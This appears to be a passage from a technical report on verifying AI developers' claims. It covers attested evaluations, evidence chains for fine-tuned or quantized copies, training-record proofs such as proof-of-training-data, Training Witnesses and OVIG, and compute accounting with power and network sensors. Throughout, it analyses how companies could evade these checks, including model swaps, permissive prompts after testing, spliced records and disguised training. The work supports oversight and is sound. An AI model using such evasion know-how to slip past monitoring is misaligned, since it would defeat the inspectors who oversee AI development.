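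AttestLLM suits a device vendor better than an inspector. Since the model runs outside the TEE, the device could use one model and hand over the layers of another for checking. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by having the hypervisor watch the running model's memory. The hypervisor relies on information from the operating system, which they assume is trustworthy, but a company under inspection controls the operating system on its own servers. The inspector would also have to keep the secret inputs and bit strings from the company, even though the company owns the weights that carry the watermarks.

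### Attested evaluations

To tie a test score to a model, the verifier needs similar evidence from the evaluation itself. The company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the company to see the test questions in advance and train the model on them. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware features could let outsiders evaluate a model without direct access to its weights.

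Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that keeps both secrets in a TEE:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, generates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it.
2. The company uses the key to send its model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test code and the test data.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the model's code and the test code from tampering with the measurements.
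4. The TEE signs the result and publishes it in a public log.
5. A TEE that serves the public later loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The signed result in step 4 has four parts:

```
Sign(TEE key, Hash(model), Hash(test code), Hash(test data), score)
```

The company could present a score from an easier test if the hash of the test data were missing, or change how the test grades answers if the hash of the test code were missing. Step 5 prevents the company from showing model A's certificate while serving model B, if users refuse answers that lack valid evidence. A user can also keep the evidence for a harmful answer and show it to a regulator.

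The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic requests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU, and the GPU was 110 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary CPU server without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

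Later measurements suggest that the hashing and signing would add little to that. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the general knowledge test on three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a confidential VM and an H100. Measurement and attestation took 0.9 to 2.5 percent of the total time when the test questions fit in protected memory. When the questions stayed on an untrusted disk, the software had to hash each one as it read it, and the share rose to between 8 and 11 percent. These figures exclude the TEE's own overhead.

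A hash identifies a test but doesn't show whether the test is good. *Laminator* therefore combines attestations with certificates from organizations that the verifier trusts. One organization can certify that a test set suits a certain purpose. Another can certify that a piece of measuring code calculates accuracy, for example, and the verifier rejects accuracy claims from any other code. Duddu and colleagues found that attesting an accuracy score added at most 0.35 percent to the computing time, though their largest model had under 15 million parameters.

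The evaluation's signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware maker behind it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This could help rival states, but it would also put the weights and test questions into each TEE, and a break in any one could leak both.

### Modified copies

Companies often change a model after testing it, and any change to the weights gives the model a new hash. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset. An adapter adds a small set of extra weights to specialize the model, often without changing the original ones. In each case, the hash of the model in use won't match the certificate, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

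The evaluator could test every copy again, or the company could present evidence of how each copy was derived from the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues take the second approach for quantization. Their TEE receives the full model, quantizes it, and signs the hashes of both versions together. The company can then have the quantized copy tested and offer the full model to the public, using the quantized copy's results as an approximation of the full model's.

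The approximation can be rough. In their own tests, the quantized model answered 51.4 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the version with 16-bit weights, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. In a test for dangerous abilities, the weaker copy's score could make the full model seem safer than it is.

Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the idea to other modifications. Leaving out the GPU's own attestation, their TEE signs:

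```
Sign(TEE key, operation, nonce,
     Hash(original model), Hash(new model), Hash(tokenizer),
     Hash(settings), Hash(method),
     [Hash(adapter), Hash(dataset)])
```

The items in square brackets are optional. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the model works with. The method is an entry in a list of known procedures, such as a particular kind of quantization. Measurement and attestation took up at most 2.3 percent of the time for fine-tuning and 4.8 percent for quantization.

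A verifier can join several of these records into a chain. Suppose a company tests model A, fine-tunes it into model B and quantizes B into model C, which it offers to the public. The inspector would need four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Hashes it links |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Model A and its score |
| Fine-tuning | Model A and model B |
| Quantization | Model B and model C |
| Inference | Model C and the answer that the inspector received |

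If one of them is missing, the inspector can't connect the answer to the score. But even a complete chain shows only where model C came from, not that it behaves like model A. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. A rule that relies on certificates would have to specify which changes leave a certificate valid. It might allow certain kinds of quantization but require a new test after any fine-tuning.

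The researchers used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to verify the protocol that produces these records. The proof assumes that the hardware is sound and excludes physical attacks, including swapping the GPU.

Duddu and He hash a model's original weights and its adapter together, so the verifier notices a new adapter immediately. But a company that gives each of a thousand customers its own adapter would have a thousand different model hashes, none of which matches the certificate for the original. If the software hashed only the original weights, the hash would match the certificate every time, but the verifier would miss the adapters.

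Watermarks have the same problems. An adapter can leave AttestLLM's watermarked weights unchanged, so the system relies on the hypervisor to detect the extra memory. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, no layer passed in full, although the TEE still decoded 85 percent of the bits correctly. When they fine-tuned only four of the 32 layers, those four failed and the rest passed. Since AttestLLM requires every bit to be correct, it rejects a fine-tuned copy just as a hash comparison would.

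### Models split across several chips

Leading models are too large for one GPU, so companies divide the weights among many. A GPU's report doesn't cover the weights, so the software in the confidential VM has to hash each part before sending it to a GPU. The verifier has to trust that software to send the same data it hashed. If the model runs on several servers, the verifier also needs a list of the parts that make up the whole model, and evidence that those servers worked together on the answer.

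No published test has yet applied these methods to a model of the size that most concerns regulators, even though attestation is now available for eight GPUs at once. Duddu and He used a single GPU. They say that connecting several should make larger models possible, but they did not try it. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the weights fit into one GPU's memory. For models that don't fit, they suggest quantization or a hash function that combines the hashes of separate pieces into one.

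### Same weights, different behavior

A model can also behave differently while the hash of its weights stays the same. A company might have its model tested with a system prompt that tells it to refuse dangerous requests, then offer it to the public with a more permissive one. The evaluation certificate and the hash would both be correct.

Duddu and He guard against this by including the system prompt in the inference attestation. If the company considers the prompt confidential, it can publish a hash so the inspector can verify that the prompt hasn't changed since the test. But the inspector would have to read the prompt to judge whether it is acceptable. Earlier messages in a conversation can also influence an answer, so Chantasantitam and colleagues include a hash of the whole chat history when they attest an answer in a longer session.

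The company may also change the text after the model has written it. In Duddu and He's system, a second model checks each answer for private information, and a third rewrites any answer that contains some. The user may therefore receive text that the attested model never wrote. The TEE signs separate attestations for these steps:

```
check    s_mon = Sign(TEE key, Hash(checking model, s_inf, verdict), nonce)
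rewrite  s_par = Sign(TEE key, Hash(rewriting model, s_inf, new text), nonce)
```

Both include the original inference attestation, so a verifier can trace the released text back to the first model's answer. A verifier who received only that attestation would find that the released text didn't match the hash in it, and could not tell an approved rewrite from a forged answer.

Running the model again can't reliably check an answer, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that the evidence ties one output to the state of the machine but doesn't show that the model would give the same output again. To reproduce the output, the verifier would need the settings for choosing words and the state of the random number generator. It would also have to repeat the same calculations in the same order, since parallel chips can round numbers differently from one run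 to the next.

Tools such as web search make the comparison with a tested model harder still. The inference attestations in these systems don't separately list the tools a model can use. Sokolov's action log does record them, but it relies on the operator's own reports. A model that can't write working malware from memory might do so after finding an example online, so a certificate from a test without web access would be weak evidence of what the same weights can do in a product that has it.

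## Tying a training record to the run that produced the model

Some proposed rules concern how a developer trained a model, and the finished weights don't reveal that. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties of a training run that a rule could limit, including the total amount of computing, the kinds of data, and the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A government might, for example, forbid training on text about breaking into computers. To show compliance, a company would give the inspector a training record, which contains the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. A company that broke the rule could instead present the record of a different, harmless run.

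### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of data and measures its error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the simplest method:

```
new weights = old weights - learning rate x gradient
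```

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers of large models routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, require two properties of a training record. It is faithful if re-running the declared training leads from each checkpoint to the next and ends at the claimed weights. It is unique if the company has no feasible way to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, even with plenty of time. A good verification method accepts nearly all true records and rejects nearly all false ones:

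```
true record:   Pr[verifier accepts] >= 1 - d1
false record:  Pr[verifier rejects] >= 1 - d2
```

Both d1 and d2 should be far below one half. In practice, a method that uses much less compute than training will miss false records that misstate only a few data points. Choi and colleagues therefore concentrate on records that misstate a substantial part of the data.

A hash of the final weights doesn't let an inspector re-run the training or rule out other training histories. If a company trained a model on forbidden data but declares harmless data, the hash is correct in both the true and the false account. Adding checkpoints makes a re-run possible but still doesn't rule out other histories. In the crudest false record, the company declares that the finished weights were its random starting point.

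### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to help customers who hire other people's computers for training check that the work was done properly. The trainer logs the checkpoints, the batches used between them, and the state of the optimizer, the software that turns gradients into weight changes. The verifier re-runs the steps between some pairs of neighboring checkpoints and measures how far each result is from the recorded one. The verifier has to allow a small difference because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips.

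A thief who has only the final weights would have to reconstruct the training steps that led to them. Jia and colleagues calculate that this takes at least as much computing as training. That protects against a thief who wants to avoid the computing, but a company hiding its data may be willing to do it. Later researchers found that early schemes of this kind could accept false records.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a public data trust could use proof-of-learning to check whether a developer first trained on a private collection. The trust would need to see the weights, because a verifier can't re-run training from encrypted checkpoints without decrypting them.

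Shavit proposed tying the record to the chips. Firmware on each chip would occasionally log a hash of the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the company would have to supply a training record that explains each logged snapshot. The two sides would then re-run parts of the declared training to check that it leads to the weights in the snapshot. If a snapshot doesn't fit any declared run, the chip took part in training that the company left out.

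The verifier can't compare the re-run with the hash directly, since a tiny rounding difference changes the hash completely. Instead, the verifier can use the hash to check that a checkpoint in the record is the one the chip held, and then compare the re-run with that checkpoint. This depends on firmware that the company can't alter. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

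Shavit's paper left open how to make the record unique. Choi and colleagues took up this problem under the name proof-of-training-data. Their prover logs the ordered data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier runs tests that need little compute on every segment between two checkpoints and re-runs only a few segments, chosen at random or because they look suspicious.

### Keeping out records joined from different runs

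A company could create a false training record by joining the beginning of one run to the end of another, and every segment except the one at the join would be genuine. If the record has 1,000 segments, an inspector who re-runs 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of picking the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, and restricting what counts as an acceptable record.

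The main constraint in proof-of-training-data is that the company can't choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both come from a public random number generator, which starts from a seed computed from the data:

```
seed = H( H(d_1) || H(d_2) || ... || H(d_n) || r )
```

Here d_1 to d_n are the individual pieces of data, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the company picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. If the company later changes one character in a document, the seed changes, and so does the order of the whole dataset. The new order won't match the old checkpoints. The constraint also prevents a company from designing data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on each piece.

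The verifier still needs a way to tell whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. Choi and colleagues found one in the way models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, they define:

```
memorization(d, W) = average loss on unseen data - loss on d
```

On average, this value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly declines. A verifier can therefore match each checkpoint to the data that produced it by sampling about 1 percent of the data.

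The same effect gives an upper limit on how much declared data a company left out of training. If unseen texts are ranked by how much their memorization rose over the segment, 10 percent of them fall in the bottom tenth by definition. Data that the model did train on should rarely fall that low. If 5 percent of a segment's declared data does, the company may have skipped up to half of that data (5/10). Since this is only an upper limit, the verifier would re-run the segment to find out how much was skipped.

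Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000.

| False record | Size of the weight change | Memorization test |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Sudden jump at the join | Memory of earlier data breaks off |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Large jump avoided | Usual pattern missing |
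| Undeclared data added to one segment | Spike in that segment | Nothing unusual |
| Declared data left out | Can hide the spike from added data | Distinguished even small omissions from honest training |

Undeclared data, in the third row, is the most worrying case for an inspector because it is what a company would most want to hide. The memorization test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which data to test. Re-running the segment revealed the addition, even when it was only 5 percent extra data of a different kind. But the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They also say their method can't detect small changes to the weights that might insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on certain inputs.

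The new tests require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training, not counting any segments that the verifier re-runs. The memorization effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters tested, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

Baker and colleagues list further constraints on faking a record. If the verifier can account for all the company's computing, the company can't use more of it to construct a false record than the declared run would have taken. The verifier could also send the company a random value during training, much like a nonce in attestation. The value would influence later results, so those results must have been produced after it was sent.

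They also want to rule out code that only looks like training, for instance because it loads finished weights instead of calculating them. The verifier could require every step to have the form

```
new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)
```

where u is a simple rule, perhaps limited to 10,000 characters of code. The verifier would check the gradients with a separate program. Baker and colleagues are unsure which combination of constraints would be enough, and note that researchers have tested only a few of them.

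### Data that the model generates during training

The seed works only if the company has the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model typically produces much of its training data itself, for example by attempting programming problems that software then grades. The next batch depends on the current weights, so the company has no finished dataset to hash and shuffle beforehand.

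Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training. It can handle data that arrives in large installments, with a new seed for each, as long as every installment is complete before training on it begins. For reinforcement learning, a verifier could still test whether the record is faithful by re-running a segment, if the company had saved the generated data. But the verifier would lose the main argument that the record is unique.

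Baker and colleagues propose inspecting the code that generates the data, to check that the company didn't generate it in a way that would help build a false record. They have no tested method for this, which is a serious gap because leading developers use reinforcement learning to train their most capable models.

### Training Witnesses

Writing the record during the run, one update at a time, also makes false records harder to construct. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes such a system, built to make machine learning research more trustworthy. A researcher who claims to have trained a model on certain data can publish a certificate that readers can check without repeating the training.

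A recording program runs next to the training software and does the following at every update:

1. It records compact fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the next batch of data.
2. The training software performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the result.
3. The program hashes these entries with the earlier record and derives a random number from the hash. If the number is low enough, it challenges the update. In the main tests, this happened for 1 percent of updates.
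4. If it challenges the update, it restores the previous state and runs the declared update itself. It compares the fingerprint of the new weights and the whole optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also compares one weight, chosen at random, exactly.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and links it to the previous entry.

The trainer can't cheat only on unchallenged updates, because the choice of which updates to challenge depends on results already in the record. It also can't keep restarting until the challenges miss the updates it cheated on, because the verifier treats an abandoned attempt as a failure. Afterwards, the verifier checks the signatures and the challenges. It also checks that each update starts from the fingerprints the previous one ended with, and that the final model matches the record.

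Recording all the weights at every update would be far too slow. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns, and hash the product:

```
fingerprint = H(W x Q)
```

If Q has 100 columns, any change to a row of W that leaves the same row of the product unchanged must alter at least 101 weights in that row, so a cheat can't avoid detection by changing only a few weights.

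The chance that k false updates all pass is at most e^k, where e is the chance that one passes. If a false update also alters the optimizer state, as undeclared data normally would with common optimizers, e is 0.99 at a challenge rate of 1 percent. The chance that all pass is then at most 37 percent for 100 false updates and less than 1 percent for 500. The system is therefore much better at detecting sustained use of undeclared data than brief use.

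The guarantee is far weaker for a change that affects only the weights and leaves the fingerprint intact. In this worst case, the program compares only a single weight per challenge, so it would detect a change to 1,000 weights in a model of two billion about once in two million challenges. In experiments, Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million parameters without disturbing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every altered version they report.

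The tests also included replacing, adding and removing training data. When 1 percent of updates were challenged, the system almost always detected changes large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. In the same tests, Choi and colleagues' memorization method did not reliably detect added data.

In training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, recording increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. The verifier needs no GPU. It can read the certificate as a stream on one processor core, using an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the certificate's length.

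The weak point is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computer and holds the signing keys. The formal proof assumes cryptographic evidence that this program ran correctly. The fast version replaces that evidence with obfuscation, which hides the keys inside deliberately confusing code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, forge or modify that code, and they call their protection of the surrounding Python code "best-effort". This may be adequate for a research leaderboard, but a state that owns the servers could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

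The system doesn't need the whole dataset in advance, which removes one obstacle to recording reinforcement learning. However, Liu and Sharma did not test that use. The certificate would show which data entered each update, but not where the data came from. The record also starts from a model that the verifier must already have. If a company fine-tunes an older model, the inspector needs separate evidence of how the older model was produced.

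### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model and worries that the provider will cut corners. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the batch order, the random seeds and all other settings before the work begins, so the provider cannot choose a convenient training history afterwards.

The provider trains the model and saves a checkpoint every s steps. After training, it commits to the checkpoints and the final model by posting their hashes on a blockchain. A public source of randomness selects the intervals to audit only after the hashes are posted. Each member of a committee re-runs the selected intervals on its own hardware, starting from the provider's checkpoint.

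At the end of an interval, a committee member has two versions of the weights, its own and the provider's. It computes the gradient for both on the same batch of data and compares the two gradients value by value. It then checks the differences at a series of percentiles against limits set in advance. The provider passes only if the differences, both absolute and relative to the size of the gradient, stay within the limits at every percentile.

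Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of Nvidia and AMD GPU and tripling the result for safety. They prefer gradients to weights because some training methods shrink unusual updates before applying them, which makes a deviation harder to see in the weights. They compare whole profiles instead of a single total because a total can hide a large change to a few values.

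In tests on four models for language, images and text classification, OVIG detected every instance of four common shortcuts in the intervals it examined: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with lower precision and altering the input data. It rejected no honest intervals. When Su and colleagues omitted the safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps.

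In a harder test, a provider who knew the rules steered Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, toward particular wrong answers as strongly as the check allowed. Without any check, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded. The same percentage succeeded with the memorization test, and none succeeded with OVIG.

Proof-of-learning also stopped all the attempts on Qwen3-4B when the verifier re-ran single steps, but none when each interval covered 2,000 steps, because the permitted distance between the weights had become too large. However, Su and colleagues used simplified versions of the rival methods, and Choi and colleagues never claimed to detect such small changes. In a related experiment, all ten targeted manipulations succeeded while the model's overall accuracy barely changed, so ordinary tests of the finished model would not have exposed them.

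The reported overhead is 14.3 percent more computing than unverified training. This figure was calculated for a run of one million steps that trains only 24.9 million of the model's weights, with a committee of five auditing 5 percent of the 2,000-step intervals. It excludes the initial work of setting the limits. The provider has to store 46 GiB of checkpoints if it saves one every 2,000 steps, compared with 91 TiB if it saves one at every step. Training all the weights would make each checkpoint roughly 160 times as large.

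Such a run has 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. If the provider cheats in one interval, there is a 95 percent chance that the committee doesn't check it. If the provider cheats in 50, the chance that the committee checks none of them is about 7 percent. Because the audit would probably miss a single instance of cheating, Su and colleagues require a deposit, about $493 in their example, which the provider loses if any audited interval fails.

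A deposit can deter a contractor who cheats to save money but won't deter a government that wants a forbidden model, so an inspector would have to audit more in that case. Checking 15 percent of the intervals would raise the overhead to 42.4 percent.

OVIG also requires an honest majority on the committee and honestly set limits, and the committee sees the weights and the training data. Su and colleagues aim to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer's state.

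### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

When a company trains a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware signs the record of the run, as in the fine-tuning tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues. A verifier can then check the record without re-running any of the training. A company that extracts the attestation key could forge such a record, but a re-run could still expose the forgery.

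A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs. The company could prove that it followed the declared training without showing anyone its data or weights, and the inspector would not have to trust the hardware. But these proofs are slow to generate. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the proofs alone could take about 40 days for a run of 18,000 updates on a model with 2 billion parameters, which is far smaller than leading models.

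| Method | Scale of the test | Added cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3 percent of training computing, before re-runs | Statistical tests and its own hardware for re-runs |
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19 percent more time | A hidden program on the trainer's computer |
| OVIG | 24.9 million trained weights in a model of 4 billion | 14.3 percent more computing | An honest committee and accurate limits |
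| Fine-tuning in a TEE | Models that fit on one GPU | Up to 2.3 percent of the time, for measuring and signing | The chip maker and the secrecy of the attestation key |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkDL) | 10 million parameters | Just under a second per update | Cryptography |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some count the verifier's work and others only the trainer's. Liu and Sharma also mention a 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that zero-knowledge verification of the largest training runs is possible. Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

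Until such proofs become practical, rival states that want to re-run each other's training need somewhere to do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for a data center that all sides trust not to leak the code, data or weights, and describes this as "a tall order". The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the original run closely enough.

To reduce that burden, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask the company to re-run a chosen segment on the company's own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier could then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until the remaining segment is small enough for the verifier to check. Choi and colleagues have not tested this version, and the verifier would still need to see the data and weights for the last segment.

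## Accounting for all the computing a chip has done

A re-run can confirm that a declared training run took place, but it can't reveal a run that the company never declared. Even if every certificate the company submits is genuine, recent and tied to the right chips and model, together they may cover only part of what the chips did. The company could withhold the certificate for a forbidden run, or count the same work twice so that one month of legitimate training seems to explain two months of chip time. To rule out both, an inspector has to find out how much computing the chips did in total and match it with declared work.

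### How a workload certificate works

Baker and colleagues outline how chips could produce workload certificates, the signed records of which code, data and model they processed. Their design assumes that secure boot keeps approved system software on the cluster's CPUs and AI chips. It works as follows:

1. The company loads a workload and declares whether it is training or inference. It also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' inputs. The code needs no separate declaration because the company loads it onto the CPUs anyway.
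2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data that moves through the cluster. During training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, so the data that the company labels as weights should appear in those exchanges.
3. The system software signs a log of what it observed.
4. The verifier later analyzes the log inside a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. It can also test there whether the model and data have the properties that the rule requires.

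The system software could also do all the checks itself and sign only the result, which would reveal less about the company's work.

The second step is the hardest. A company can hide weights in output that looks like something else, and a cluster can generate its own training data, so the software has to track what happens inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Ordinary scientific computing, such as a physics simulation, adds another complication because it has no model weights to declare. The company would have to run it on other chips or agree with the verifier on a separate way to check it.

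Open-source software can already issue a limited version of these certificates, which attests that certain code and data produced a model. But as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, such software doesn't prevent a developer from running other programs that create no record.

### Showing that no certificate is missing

One remedy is for each chip to count the certificates it has issued or started. The chip stores the count so that it can only increase, for instance by burning a microscopic fuse for each new entry. When the inspector asks for the count, the system software signs it together with the inspector's nonce.

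Suppose a chip reports 412 certificates on March 1 and 431 on April 1. The company must give the inspector 19 certificates for March. If it hands over 18, the inspector knows that one is missing, but not what it covered.

The chips could also keep the certificates themselves in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspector would then need evidence that the chips never lost power, such as a startup password still in memory. A stricter option is offline licensing, in which a chip periodically shares its certificates and loses some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time.

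All these methods rely on the approved system software. A chip that runs without it issues no certificates and doesn't add to the count, so the inspector also needs the evidence of continuous firmware described earlier. Compute accounting separately checks the certificates against a total that the verifier can establish in another way.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Each certificate would state how much chip time the workload used. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that run continuously for 30 days, and its certificates add up to 6.9 million chip-hours:

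```
total        = 10,000 chips x 24 hours x 30 days = 7,200,000 chip-hours
certified    =                                     6,900,000 chip-hours
unexplained  =                                       300,000 chip-hours (4.2 percent)
```

The missing hours equal the work of 417 chips for the whole month, but there may be an innocent reason. If electricity meters show that chips were off for repairs for 200,000 of those hours, only 100,000 remain unexplained, or 1.4 percent.

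Measurement error can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. If the total could be wrong by 1 percent and the certified hours by 2 percent, the true gap is anywhere between 90,000 and 510,000 chip-hours. If the certified hours could be wrong by 5 percent, that error alone could be as large as 345,000 chip-hours, which is more than the measured gap, so the inspector cannot tell whether anything is missing.

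How small the gap needs to be depends on what someone could do with it. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises assuming that an actor with enough will and resources can deceive any verification method. It adopts former US arms control negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification works if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. It adds that even a method that falls short of this standard can deter cheating, because the cheat can't be sure of escaping detection. The brief is about military systems such as drones, but Nitze's standard also applies to data centers.

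Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips for several months, so 417 chips for one month would fall below their threshold. But the same percentage gap would let a company with a million chips hide the work of about 42,000, so a fixed percentage is a poor standard for large companies.

Counting the same work twice would hide computing that hasn't been accounted for. An inspector can easily discard an exact copy of a certificate, but it is harder to deal with a company that claims to have run nearly the same workload again, or that declares code padded with calculations it never carried out. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how often near-duplicates may appear, searching the code for calculations that don't affect the result, and requiring the company to reproduce intermediate values. They consider padded code the hardest of these problems.

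### Estimating the total without the chips' help

If the verifier doesn't trust the chips to report their own hours, it can use sensors outside them. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

| What the verifier measures | How it calculates the declared share | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that the chips were active | Divides the declared operations by the highest rate the chips could realistically reach | Nobody knows that rate exactly |
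| Power use, converted into a number of operations | Compares this number with the declared operations | The energy per operation varies |
| Active hours, plus the pattern of power use or data traffic | Counts the hours whose pattern fits a verified workload | A different workload might produce the same pattern |

The first method depends on utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves:

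```
chip-hours explained = declared operations
                       / (peak operations per hour x utilization)
```

Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the workload and hardware. Suppose the 10,000 chips can each perform 4 × 10^18 operations per hour at their peak, and the company declares 1.104 × 10^25 operations. At 40 percent utilization, this work takes 6.9 million chip-hours, as in the earlier example. At 50 percent, it takes 5.52 million, and the unexplained time rises from 4.2 percent of the total to 23 percent, or 1.68 million chip-hours.

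If the verifier underestimates the efficiency of the company's software, it would credit the company with hours that the company didn't need and could use for something else. Too high an estimate would lead the verifier to accuse an honest company whose software is less efficient. Baker and colleagues prefer a high estimate, and suggest that the verifier help the company reach it.

### What power sensors can show

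The second method in the table runs into a basic ambiguity. A power meter records one total:

```
energy = energy per declared operation x declared operations
       + energy per hidden operation   x hidden operations
       + overhead
```

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format, and the chip's voltage. The company controls all three, and the power meter can't detect them. A chip doing a few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore draw the same power as one doing many operations that each use less.

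Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden computing this ambiguity allows. In the worst case, the power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. It is an upper limit that assumes the value most favorable to the cheat at every point, but they also found that a cheat could hide at least 41 percent.

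Further restrictions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, lower the limit to 5.9 percent. This figure counts operations instead of chip-hours, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4.2 percent in the earlier example. It also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. Even so, it suggests that power totals alone could not resolve a gap of a few percent.

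Patterns in the current are more informative. In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. In November, Kimpson (2026) gave a first figure in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A probe on the supply line of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, answered queries or trained a model. A statistical model learned the patterns that permitted work produces in the current, without any examples of training, and flagged whatever differed from them.

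The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier classifiers that learned from examples of training did worse on unfamiliar disguises, and a classifier's detection rate fell to 43 percent on one such disguise.

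The result comes from one GPU and a small language model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. False alarms could also become a serious burden. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one every 8.8 hours, the inspector would receive more than 1,100 an hour. That figure is based on a single false alarm, which is not enough to estimate the true rate, but the rate would have to be much lower for the inspector to investigate every alarm.

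The method also depends on reference recordings of permitted work. If the inspector forgets to record a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But if training took place during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later without any sign of trouble. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some faulty references, but Kimpson found others that passed. The method still lacks control over what the chips do while the inspector records them.

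### Network taps and trusted clusters

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. Unlike a power meter, it can show what data the chips exchange. Neither device depends on the prover's attestation keys.

Baker and colleagues compare taps at two levels. Taps between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would reveal the most, but they would have to handle terabytes per second and fit into tightly packed proprietary hardware. Taps between servers handle about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to install, but they miss whatever happens inside a server. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. The verifier would then have to determine whether the samples are consistent only with the declared code, which is an unsolved problem.

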